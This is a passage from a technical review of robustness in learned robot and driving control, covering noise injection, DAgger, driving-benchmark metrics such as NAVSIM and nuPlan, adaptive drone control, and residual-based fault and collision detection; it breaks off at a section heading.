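Images can also be corrected before the policy receives them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues added a conventional image filter to X-VLA and tested it on 300 sensor-noise pairs without retraining the policy. Without any signal that an event has occurred, the filter estimates how grainy each image is and checks for nearly black rectangles. If either exceeds a threshold, it fills in the rectangles from the surrounding pixels and smooths the grain.

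The filter raised success after the event from 40.7 to 47.7 per cent and hardly changed success without the event. It turned 33 failed trials into successes and 12 successful trials into failures. Filtering every image worked about as well, so the test does not show that the quality check itself is useful. With the filter, the noise still lowered success by 19.3 percentage points.

The filter suits the simulated damage unusually well because it detects the kind of black rectangles the simulator produced. Glare or a greasy lens would look different. Processing a pair of damaged images took about 49 milliseconds, which would add to the inference delay on a real arm.

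### Pushes and noisy commands

None of the eight events in *LIBERO-MAX* applies a force to the arm. Instead, objects move instantly to new places before the gripper has picked anything up. A person who bumps a real arm may also twist the cup in its gripper, and the joint controller pushes back before the policy receives its next image. The simulated trials include neither effect. Automated checks confirmed that objects remained supported, visible and within the workspace, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues had not finished the human checks that every changed task was still possible. Part of the measured performance loss may therefore be unavoidable.

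Vaaler and colleagues came a little closer to a push by adding noise to the robot's commands in Metaworld, a simulated benchmark of single-arm tasks. The noise at each step was

$$\epsilon_t = \rho\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma w_t$$

where *w*<sub>t</sub> is a fresh random number, σ sets the typical size of the noise and ρ sets how much carries over from one step to the next. With ρ near 0 the gripper jitters, while with ρ near 1 it drifts in one direction for a while, as if somebody were leaning on it. The commands are gripper velocities, so the noise displaces the gripper and the policy has to bring it back.

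Adaptive Mean Flow replans at every step. To keep the motion smooth, it starts each prediction from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step and mixed with random noise. The next action keeps much of its old value, while the last one starts as pure noise, so the policy can change distant actions freely. The network then produces the new plan in a single pass, which takes 14 milliseconds, compared with 54 for a conventional policy of the same kind and 79 for one with real-time chunking.

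On two tasks that every tested policy solved almost perfectly without noise, Adaptive Mean Flow's performance fell the least as the noise grew. A policy that executed eight actions at a time did worst on average, most clearly when closing a tap. This supports the usual control argument that frequent feedback helps against continuing disturbances. However, the test covers only wrong commands, which the joint controller carries out, whereas it resists a push from a hand.

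Vaaler and colleagues also ran the method on real arms, without pushing them. It aligned a T-shaped block in 12 of 20 attempts, against 7 of 20 for each of the other two policies. It picked a block off a moving conveyor belt in 22 of 40 attempts, against 19 and 16. Differences this small could easily be chance. The arm's tendency to get stuck was more noticeable. In nearly all its failures at placing a lid on a box, it aligned the lid and then did not let go. Reusing the previous plan probably contributed, since opening a gripper requires an abrupt change in the command.

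People did interfere with the arms in Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, which trains policies on real robots by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers disturbed finished policies in these ways:

| Task | Disturbance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | Pulling and dragging during the grasp | 90% |
| Folding a towel | Pulling and dragging before the fold | 90% |
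| Unscrewing a nut | Turning it the wrong way for up to 4 seconds | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Repeatedly dragging the block away | 100% |
| Folding a box | Dragging, pushing and tapping | 100% |

These disturbance tests are much closer to what happens in a workshop, and the average success rate of 96 per cent is impressive. But the results section doesn't give the number of trials. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which would fit ten trials per test. If so, even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74 per cent. The undisturbed results are much better supported, with 50 to 250 attempts per task and no failures.

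Lei and colleagues also carried out the disturbances themselves, and they do not report how hard they pulled. They did not disturb the policies that had learned by imitation alone, so the trials cannot show how much of the resilience came from reinforcement learning. Some of it may come from the tasks, because a T-shaped block that somebody has dragged away is in a new starting position, and training had already covered many of those. The moved-container test in *DREAM-Chunk*, described earlier, included a comparison, which makes its improvement easier to interpret even though its success rate was lower.

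### Adding noise while the expert acts

A policy can learn a correction only if its training includes the deviation and some indication of the right response. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such examples, which fits Goyal's measurements in the previous section.

One remedy is to disturb the demonstrator. The robot adds a random amount to each action that the expert chooses, and the expert has to correct the result. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, without the added noise. In the notation of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, whose theorem on chunk length appeared in the previous section, the state evolves as

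$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; \pi^*(x_t) + \sigma z_t\big)$$

where *f* describes the plant, π* is the expert, *z*<sub>t</sub> is random with a size of at most 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The training data pairs each state *x*<sub>t</sub> with the clean action π*(*x*<sub>t</sub>).

When the cup is pushed from behind, its error *x* grows by 10 per cent a step unless corrected, and the expert in this example corrects it by applying *u* = −0.6*x*. If the expert always keeps the cup exactly on its line, the recorded actions are all zero, so a policy that does nothing imitates them perfectly but loses the cup after the first knock. Adding random pushes of up to 1 mm a step during the demonstrations moves the cup off its line by about 0.67 mm (root mean square). The policy that does nothing then gets the expert's action wrong by about 0.4 mm at a typical step, an error that can be detected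 and corrected in training.

Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee. If half the demonstrations contain noise and half do not, then

$$J_{\text{traj}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\, J_{\text{demo}}$$

up to constants that depend on the plant and the expert. *J*<sub>demo</sub> is the policy's squared error in predicting the expert's actions on this mixture. *J*<sub>traj</sub> is the squared distance between the policy's trajectory and the expert's, added up over the *T* steps of the task and capped at each step. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, where ordinary imitation can suffer exponential growth. The σ² reflects how visible a wrong response is in the data. Halving the noise in the cup example halves the cup's typical error, so a missing correction contributes only a quarter as much to the squared training error.

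The theorem requires the expert to stabilise the plant but, unlike the guarantee for chunking, does not require the plant to be stable on its own. Both the plant and the policies must also respond smoothly. A hard contact, such as a peg catching on the rim of a hole, violates this condition. The noise must stay below a limit that depends on that smoothness. The clean half of the data matters because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average path, so a policy trained only on noisy trajectories may never learn exactly what to do on the undisturbed path.

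Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated running figures, with trained networks as experts. On one of these, HalfCheetah, adding noise in a single round of data collection worked about as well as DAgger and DART, two methods that collect data in several rounds. At high noise levels, policies performed very badly if the data recorded the noisy actions instead of the intended ones. Once the data contained enough noisy trajectories, their exact share made little difference. Noise also improved a policy for Tool Hang, the simulated insertion task, when only 50 demonstrations were available.

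A network can respond immediately and exactly to each random push, but a person steering an arm remotely reacts late, so the recorded intention may be a response to an earlier state. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues themselves warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit very dexterous tasks.

The method covers small deviations that the robot's own actions can cause. This is efficient against compounding error, because a policy's mistakes also act through those actions, and the most sensitive directions receive the most data. In the cup example, though, pushes of up to 1 mm never move the cup more than 2 mm off its line, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover from a 50 mm shove. Noise in the arm's actions also can't move a cup to the other side of the table while the arm is still reaching for it. The method therefore trains a policy to return to its planned path, but teaches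 it little about what to do when that path is no longer correct.

DART (Laskey et al., 2017) also adds noise while the expert acts, but shapes the noise to resemble the errors of the policy in training. It likewise does not prepare the policy for objects being moved by something other than the robot.

### Corrections on the policy's own mistakes

In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the learned policy chooses the actions, and an expert labels each resulting state with the action the expert would have taken. These state-action pairs join the training data, the policy trains again, and the process repeats. HG-DAgger, which Zeng and colleagues used in the work described in the previous section, is a variant of this method.

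The states DAgger collects come from the policy's own attempts, so they can be much farther from the demonstrations than the states small noise would reach. If the policy tends to stop two centimetres short of the cup, the data will soon include that position and the expert's correction. An early policy may also reach situations that a later one never encounters, and the expert's effort on those is largely wasted. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues suspect that this is why DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise on Humanoid, a simulated figure that is harder to control.

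DAgger's training data covers only what happens during collection. If nobody touches the table while the robot attempts the task, the expert's corrections will not cover a cup that someone moves. An engineer could fill this gap by moving objects during collection, which would take more of the expert's time but require no change to the method.

### Learning from rewards and randomised scenes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert to specify the right action. *RL-100* begins with an average of 115 demonstrations per task, then improves the policy on about 570 recorded attempts and about 430 more while the robot practises. The better of two imitation methods had an average success rate of 67.8 per cent. *RL-100* reached 91.8 per cent after training on the recorded attempts and 100 per cent after the practice. The practice took about 85 hours of robot time over all tasks, compared with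 12.5 hours for the demonstrations.

The attempts included the policy's own mistakes and the random variations it tried, so training covered recoveries that no person demonstrated. Training did not include deliberate pushes, so the good results under disturbance must come from recoveries similar to those the policy practiced, from the feedback in the joint controllers, or from both.

With reinforcement learning, the reward also determines what counts as a good response. For most tasks, *RL-100* rewards completion and penalises slow or jerky motion. A supervisor can stop an unsafe attempt, which then receives no reward, but no reward term penalises pressing against a person's hand. A policy that pushes past a hand can therefore receive the same reward as one that yields, if both finish on time. The simulated arm of Bronars and colleagues, described in the first section, also learned to be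 stiff or soft depending on the reward.

Such disturbances are easy to produce in simulation and do no harm there. Domain randomisation varies quantities such as friction, mass, lighting and camera position at random between simulated trials, so the policy has to work across the whole range. This helps if the real robot falls within that range. The policy gets no training on a sticky joint or a kind of reflection that the simulator cannot produce, however wide the other ranges are.

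*RoboPRO* shows that the benefit of varied training can depend closely on what is varied. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations with and without clutter and tested it on 12 tasks, with 240 attempts in each condition.

| Training scenes | Success in clean scenes | Success in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000, all clean | 71.2% | 23.8% |
| 8,000, all cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| 8,000, half of each | 77.9% | 50.2% |

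Training in cluttered scenes more than doubled the success rate in clutter. The gain also depended on the demonstrations, which came from a motion planner that steered around the obstacles. Imitation learning in randomised scenes needs an expert that responds correctly to each variation, while reinforcement learning has to learn that response by trial and error.

The obstacles in these scenes were in place before the arm moved. Many randomised simulators also set their values once per trial, so a policy may learn to handle a hundred cup positions from trials in which the cup never moves during the reach. To train a policy for that movement, the simulator has to move the cup while the arm is reaching, at varying times and by varying distances. Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose generating such trials for training and keeping their 8,000 pairs for testing, but they have not yet trained a policy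 this way.

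## Feedback and disturbances in learned vehicle control

In driving research, "open loop" can mean execution without new observations, but it can also mean a way of scoring a planner. The planner receives images from a recorded human drive, outputs a trajectory for each one, and is scored on how closely the trajectories match what the driver did. Even a policy that replans ten times a second may have only an open-loop score. Each image shows the road from the human driver's position, whatever the planner output before, so the test doesn't measure how the planner responds to a gust of wind or to its own mistakes.

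The usual measure is the L2 error, the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds.

### How a low error can hide a drifting car

Let *y* be a car's distance to the left of the lane centre in metres, and let *u* be the sideways movement that the planner chooses for the next half second:

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t)$$

Suppose the human driver corrects half of any offset at each step (*u* = −0.5*y*) and typically stays within 5 cm of the centre. Policy A has learned to drive straight ahead but pulls slightly to the left. Policy B has learned the human's correction but pulls more strongly to the left.

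| | Policy A: *u* = 0.02 | Policy B: *u* = −0.5*y* + 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the recorded drive | 3.2 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Error if the car is 1 m off centre | 52 cm | 4 cm |
| When driving | Drifts 85 cm in about 21 seconds | Settles 8 cm off centre |
| After a gust moves the car 50 cm | Never comes back | Almost back after 2.5 seconds |

Policy A scores better on the recorded drive but leaves the lane on the road. The recorded drive contains only small offsets, so the missing correction adds very little to the error. On the road, Policy A's small errors compound because its rule doesn't respond to *y*, and a car 1.8 metres wide has 85 cm to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. A test with images from a metre off centre would make the flaw obvious, and training on such images could remove it.

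### Shifted cameras and perturbed drives

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, obtained images from off-course positions without anyone having to drive off course. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and trained a network to steer from single images. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the central camera would have recorded if the car had been off to one side. Software created further shifts and rotations by warping these images as if everything below the horizon were flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. The researchers labelled each shifted image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

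Bojarski and colleagues warn that without these images the car would slowly drift off the road, but they report no test of a network trained without them. On a typical drive in New Jersey, their network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Their simulator counts each human takeover as six seconds. If takeovers also took six seconds on the road, 98 per cent would mean one about every five minutes.

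In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) avoided the distorted images. Their network, developed at Google and Waymo, receives a top-down drawing of the road, the route and other road users, which software can redraw with the car somewhere else. They moved the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Extra terms in the training loss penalised any predicted path that did either.

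They then placed a simulated car off centre and at an angle before a curve, in 20 variations. A network trained by imitation alone, on about 60 days of driving, recovered in none. When perturbed examples were added to the training, it recovered in the half with lower starting speeds. It recovered in all 20 once training also included the penalties and gave less weight to imitation. The final network drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planners.

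The car's past motion can also mislead a network. In the training data, a human driver is already slowing down just before stopping at a stop sign, so the network may learn to brake only when the car has recently been braking. Such a network won't start braking when it drives by itself. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples to prevent this.

Researchers still train driving models on perturbed drives. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) generated about 10.9 million altered trajectories, with changed speeds, lane departures and forced collisions, to teach a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model to improve poor plans.

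### What scores on recorded drives predict

Bansal and colleagues found the same paradox in their tests as in the lane example. On 10,000 recorded examples, the network trained by imitation alone had smaller errors than the final network, even though the final network drove far better.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested this relationship more broadly. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each one at several stages of training. They compared each version's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips.

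Discarding the worse half narrows the range of errors, which tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, the correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included deliberate steering noise, and to 0.77 when they included views from side cameras. The lane example suggests why, since a model that fails to steer back to the centre makes a large error only on images taken off centre.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that planners with better scores on recorded drives can drive worse. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real traffic. Its recorded-drive score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. Its driving scores measure collisions, progress and comfort while the planner controls the car, with other vehicles either reacting to it or replaying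 their recorded motion. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Recorded-drive score | Driving, reactive traffic | Driving, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (a simple car-following rule) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Open (a small network) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed (rules that test 15 paths) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of how weakly the recorded-drive score is related to driving performance. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and lets a network adjust the rest to resemble human driving. The simulator's tracking controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car moves exactly as it does under PDM-Closed, yet the recorded-drive score doubles. When the network could adjust the whole plan, the driving score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

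All the planners received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, which makes the task easier for hand-written rules than it would be on a real road. The reactive traffic also follows the IDM rule, which could favour planners built on it, but these planners did equally well in replayed traffic.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that received no images, only the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and an instruction such as "turn left". Its average L2 error on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, was 0.35 metres. Two well-known camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres in versions that received the car's motion as well as images.

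Li, Yu and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's images with blank ones, and its error rose only to 0.46 metres. When they instead gave it a false speed of zero, its error rose to 6.16 metres. About 74 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually almost right. A network without cameras cannot detect a pedestrian, yet it ranked with the best planners on this test.

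### Benchmarks in which the car moves

The Bench2Drive benchmark has the planner drive a simulated car in CARLA. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but commits both infractions scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that the planners have already seen the test towns during training, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would drive on unfamiliar streets.

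NAVSIM sits between the two kinds of test. The planner receives one recorded image and outputs a four-second trajectory, which a simulated car then follows while other vehicles replay their recorded motion. The planner receives no new image during those four seconds, so the car runs open-loop. However, the score depends on where the car goes and not on how closely it follows the human's path:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

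*NC* is 0 (or ½ in some cases) after a collision that is the car's fault, and *DAC* is 0 if the car leaves the road. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. The other terms reward progress (*EP*), comfort (*C*) and keeping enough time to avoid a collision (*TTC*).

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested on both benchmarks. These are five of the eight:

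| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes without infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

Even SparseDriveV2, which had the highest driving score in their collection, failed to complete 66 of the 220 routes cleanly. Policies that output steering, throttle and brake directly have also improved. The one in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored 77.9 and completed 55 per cent of the routes without infractions.

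The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90 over the eight planners. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score over seven planners, although the values in their table give about −0.14. If L2 error were a useful measure, the correlation would be close to −1, because lower error should go with better driving. NAVSIM's score therefore looks much more informative than L2 error, but the samples are tiny and the two sets of planners differ.

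They argue that SafeDrive did poorly because it drives too cautiously and is penalized for slowness. This is doubtful, because the driving scores in this comparison come from a version of the protocol that, by their own description, reports slow driving separately and does not deduct points for it.

### Testing recovery with rendered images

A high NAVSIM score still doesn't show whether a planner can recover from an offset, because every image comes from the human's path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added such a test in NAVSIM v2:

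1. The planner outputs a four-second trajectory from a real image. A simulated car follows it, and the result gets a score *s*<sub>1</sub>.
2. Software has already rendered camera images from about 12 places that the car might have reached by then, up to two metres to either side of the human's position. The planner outputs a new trajectory from each, which gets its own score.
3. The average of these later scores, *s*<sub>2</sub>, gives most weight to the places closest to where the first trajectory ended. The final score is *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub>.

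The weight of a place at distance *r* from that endpoint is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2σ²), with σ² = 0.1. With distances in metres, a view half a metre away is weighted 29 per cent as much as one at the endpoint, so the test mainly covers recovery from small errors.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's driving score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. It needed about 13 planner outputs per scene instead of 80. But all 83 planners received exact positions instead of images, so this result supports the scoring method but doesn't test how realistic the rendered images are. Many of the planners were also variants of the same few designs.

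The public leaderboard uses 450 difficult scenes. These are some of its scores from March 2026:

| Planner | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | Own motion | 11.4 |
| Small network | Own motion | 14.1 |
| LTF | Front cameras | 25.1 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Exact positions | 56.6 |

A network without cameras, which did very well on nuScenes, ranks near the bottom here. The totals are low partly because the method multiplies the scores from its two stages, so a planner that scores 75 in both gets 56.

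Cao and colleagues used LTF to check whether poor image quality caused the lower scores. LTF scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same viewpoints and 44.2 on the shifted views. They conclude that the planner is sensitive to leaving the human's path. That is probably part of the reason, but the later scenes also seem harder in themselves. PDM-Closed, which uses no images, kept to the road in only 90.6 per cent of the second-stage tests, compared with 98.8 per cent in the first stage. LTF's figure fell by a similar amount, from 79.5 to 70.2 per cent.

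Neural-rendering simulators generate a new camera image after every movement of the car, so errors can build up over a drive. Bojarski and colleagues generated such images in 2016 by warping recorded video. Newer simulators reconstruct the street in three dimensions. *Driving on Registers* (2026) tested DrivoR in one of them, HUGSIM, without retraining the model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends testing a planner both on real recordings and in a simulator that reacts to it.

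### What the tracking controller can correct

nuPlan and NAVSIM v2 use a conventional controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), to make the simulated car follow a trajectory. An LQR calculates the feedback gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and squared control effort. The simulators predict the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel that rolls without slipping.

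On a straight road, a simple steering rule of this kind is

$$\delta = -k_1 e - k_2 \psi$$

where δ is the steering angle, *e* is the distance from the planned path and ψ is the error in the car's heading. Suppose a side wind, or a road that slopes to one side, makes a car at 20 metres a second slide sideways by 10 cm every second. Without a correction, the car would leave its lane in under nine seconds. With illustrative gains of *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.05 radians per metre and *k*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, it instead settles 5 cm off the path and points 0.3 degrees into the wind. Integral action would remove the last 5 cm. On a hill, feedback on speed similarly adds throttle or brake until the engine or brakes reach their limit.

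Low grip is different because it limits how strongly the controller can correct. A curve with a radius of 50 metres, taken at 15 metres a second, requires a sideways acceleration of 15²/50 = 4.5 metres per second squared. Tyres can supply roughly 8 on dry asphalt but only about 3 on packed snow. On snow, the car therefore slides wide and the controller steers harder, but the front tyres cannot produce any more sideways force. The planner has to prevent this by slowing the car to about 12 metres a second before the curve. nuPlan and NAVSIM v2 simulate the car with a bicycle model that never slips, which cannot reproduce such a slide, so their scores don't measure driving on snow or ice.

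The tracking controller also can't correct a wrong plan, and when each new trajectory starts at the car's current position, the planner has to correct even for a gust. If policy A from the lane example replans this way every half second, the car stays 50 cm off centre after the gust, however good its tracking controller is.

A planner can allow for the tracking controller's imperfections. In nuPlan, even the human driver's recorded path scored only 94 in replayed traffic, partly because the LQR tracking controller sometimes drifted from it. PDM-Closed simulates each of its 15 candidate paths with the same kind of controller and chooses by where the car would end up. It also brakes hard if even the best path leads to a collision within two seconds in simulation.

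### A quadrotor that adapts to wind

Wind is a much bigger disturbance for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, because it has no tyres to hold it in place. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) uses learning in the tracking controller and leaves the choice of path to something else. The controller estimates the force of the air on the drone as

$$f \approx \phi(x)\,a$$

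where *x* is the drone's state, including its speed and orientation. A neural network computes φ(*x*), a set of basic force patterns that are common to all winds. The short list of coefficients *a* sets how much each pattern contributes in the current wind. The network learns its patterns in advance from only 12 minutes of flight data and then stays fixed. During flight, the controller updates only the coefficients, using both the tracking error and the error in its force estimate, and adjusts its commands to cancel the estimated force.

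Integral action can also cancel a steady wind, but it stores only a single running total. When the drone turns or speeds up, the force changes and the total has to build up again. Neural-Fly's patterns describe how the force varies with the drone's motion, so the same coefficients can remain useful through a manoeuvre.

In a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 metres a second, Neural-Fly kept a drone substantially closer to its path than leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers did. The wind's force grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a hovering drone faces about four times as much force at 12 metres a second as at 6.

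The method also has a proof of exponential stability, which Figure's learned joint controller lacks. The proof is possible because the network stays fixed in flight, and the few numbers that do change enter the equation linearly. As with a car on snow, though, estimating the wind doesn't help once the rotors can't produce enough force to resist it.

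## Detecting faults in sensors, motors and contact

Neural-Fly estimates a force missing from its basic model and cancels it. A fault detector uses the same kind of estimate to detect whether something has broken. It uses a model of the machine to predict what the sensors should read, given the commands, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement to get the residual. A statistical test then checks whether the residual is too large to be noise. If it is, the pattern of residuals across joints, poses and time helps to identify the faulty part, a step engineers call isolation.

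### A residual for one joint

Take an arm with a single shoulder joint that lifts it from horizontal to straight up. Gravity pulls on the joint with 20 newton-metres when the arm is horizontal and not at all when it points straight up. If *q* is the angle above horizontal, *ω* the joint's speed and *J* its inertia, then

$$J\dot\omega = \tau - 20\cos q + d$$

where τ is the commanded torque and *d* is any torque the model leaves out, such as a push from a hand or torque that the motor failed to deliver.

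An observer is a copy of the model that runs alongside the machine and uses measurements to stay in step with it. This one predicts the joint's momentum, *Jω*:

$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau - 20\cos q + r, \qquad r = K(J\omega - \hat p)$$

Subtracting the prediction from the true equation gives *ṙ* = *K*(*d* − *r*), so the residual *r* approaches the missing torque *d*, closing about 63 per cent of the gap in 1/*K* seconds.

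Suppose the arm holds still in three poses. The table gives the residual in newton-metres at each pose for three cases. In the first, the motor delivers only 90 per cent of the commanded torque. In the second, the encoder (the sensor that measures the joint angle) reads two degrees too high. In the third, the arm has no fault but holds a 320-gram cup, 70 centimetres from the joint, that the model does not include.

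| Pose | Weak motor | Biased encoder | Unmodelled cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | −2.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 45 degrees up | −1.6 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Straight up | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The weak motor is easiest to detect when the arm is horizontal, because the controller has to command 22.2 newton-metres to obtain 20. The biased encoder makes the observer calculate gravity for the wrong angle. The resulting error is largest near the top, where the torque from gravity changes fastest with the angle.

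A fault is detectable if it changes the residual. If this joint turned about a vertical axis, gravity would drop out of the equation and a constant encoder bias would leave the residual at zero. A sudden bias would still be obvious at first, since a two-degree jump between samples a millisecond apart looks like a speed of 35 radians a second. A bias that grew slowly would barely change the residual. A second encoder on the other side of the gearbox would reveal it, because the two readings would disagree.

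A fault is isolable if its residual pattern differs from those of the other possible causes. The weak motor and the cup produce the same residual in every resting pose, so no statistical test on these residuals can distinguish them. Opening the gripper can distinguish them, because the residual disappears if the cup caused it.

Cars have similar ambiguities. The turn rate expected from a car's speed and steering angle can differ from the rate its gyroscope measures, either because the gyroscope has an offset or because the tyres are sliding. On a straight road with good grip, the tyres aren't sliding, so any difference comes from the offset.

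### How long to wait before raising an alarm

The simplest test compares each residual with a fixed threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, while a high one misses small faults. The cumulative-sum test can detect smaller faults because it adds up evidence over time:

$$g(t) = \max\big(0,\; g(t-1) + r(t) - v\big)$$

The test raises an alarm when *g* exceeds a threshold *h*. The input *r* is the residual divided by the standard deviation of its noise. The test subtracts the allowance *v* at every step, so ordinary noise keeps pulling *g* back to zero, while a lasting shift larger than *v* makes *g* climb. A second copy of the test, applied to −*r*, detects shifts in the other direction. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *v* to half the shift the test should detect, which gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms.

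Run-length tables give the average number of samples before an alarm. These values for *v* = 0.5 come from SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), the manual for a statistics program. The column for false alarms per second assumes 1,000 samples a second.

| Threshold *h* | Samples between false alarms | False alarms per second | Samples to detect a shift of 1 | Samples to detect a shift of 0.25 |
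|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 77 |
| 5 | 931 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 142 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 251 |

A factory that measures one part a minute might accept a false alarm every 335 samples, or about every five and a half hours. At the same rate per sample, a joint controller running at 1,000 hertz would raise about three false alarms a second. Testing both directions on seven joints with *h* = 5 would raise about 15 a second, if the joints' errors were independent.

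The time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with *h*, while the time needed to detect a shift of 1 grows only in proportion to *h*. By a standard approximation, *h* = 13.2 gives one false alarm an hour per test and detects the shift in about 27 samples, or 27 milliseconds. A fixed threshold with as few false alarms as a cumulative sum with *h* = 5 takes an average of 52 samples to detect a shift of 1, while the cumulative sum takes 10.4. For a shift of 4, the fixed threshold is faster, at 1.2 samples against 2.0. A sensible design therefore uses a fixed threshold for large, sudden events and a cumulative sum for small, lasting ones.

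These figures are optimistic for robots. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the documentation for a program that calculates run lengths, specifies independent, normally distributed data. An observer with *K* = 50 per second smooths its output so much that successive samples at 1,000 hertz have a correlation of about 0.95. Noise then stays on one side of zero for many samples in a row, and the cumulative sum grows as it would after a real shift. Engineers therefore have to check the threshold *h* against long recordings of fault-free motion.

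### The momentum observer for a whole arm

When a person's shoulder blocks a moving arm, the contact adds a torque that the arm's model does not predict. De Luca and co-workers treated such a collision as if it were a fault in the motors, which allowed them to detect it with a residual. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, survey this method and its alternatives. For an arm with several joints and no friction, the equation of motion is

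$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) = \tau + \tau_{ext}$$

*M* is the arm's inertia matrix, which depends on the arm's pose. The *C* term covers the forces that moving joints exert on one another, *g* stands for gravity, and τ<sub>ext</sub> is the torque that outside contact produces at each joint. Solving this equation directly for τ<sub>ext</sub> requires the acceleration, but differentiating the encoder readings twice to get it amplifies their noise.

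The momentum *p* = *Mq̇* avoids the problem. Its rate of change is *Mq̈* + *Ṁq̇*. Replacing *Mq̈* from the equation of motion and using the identity *Ṁ* = *C* + *C*<sup>T</sup> gives

$$\dot p = \tau + \tau_{ext} + C^{T}\dot q - g$$

which contains no acceleration. The observer copies every term except the unknown one and puts the residual in its place:

$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau + C^{T}\dot q - g + r, \qquad r = K(p - \hat p)$$

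Subtracting the two equations leaves

$$\dot r = K(\tau_{ext} - r)$$

The residual therefore follows the external torque through a first-order filter, as in the single joint. After a sudden, steady contact it rises as τ<sub>ext</sub>(1 − *e*<sup>−*Kt*</sup>). With *K* = 50 per second and an alarm threshold of 4 newton-metres, a torque of 20 newton-metres triggers the alarm after 4.5 milliseconds, a torque of 5 triggers it after 32 milliseconds, and a torque of 3.9 never triggers it.

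Each component of *r* follows the torque at its own joint, so *r* also helps to locate the contact. A force on the fourth link can turn the first four joints but not the joints beyond it. The last joint with a residual above its threshold therefore indicates the link that was hit. This method can fail when the force passes through a joint's axis and produces no torque there. It also can't always distinguish contact from a motor fault, because a weak motor in the first joint and a push on the first link both affect only the first component.

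### Measured detection times

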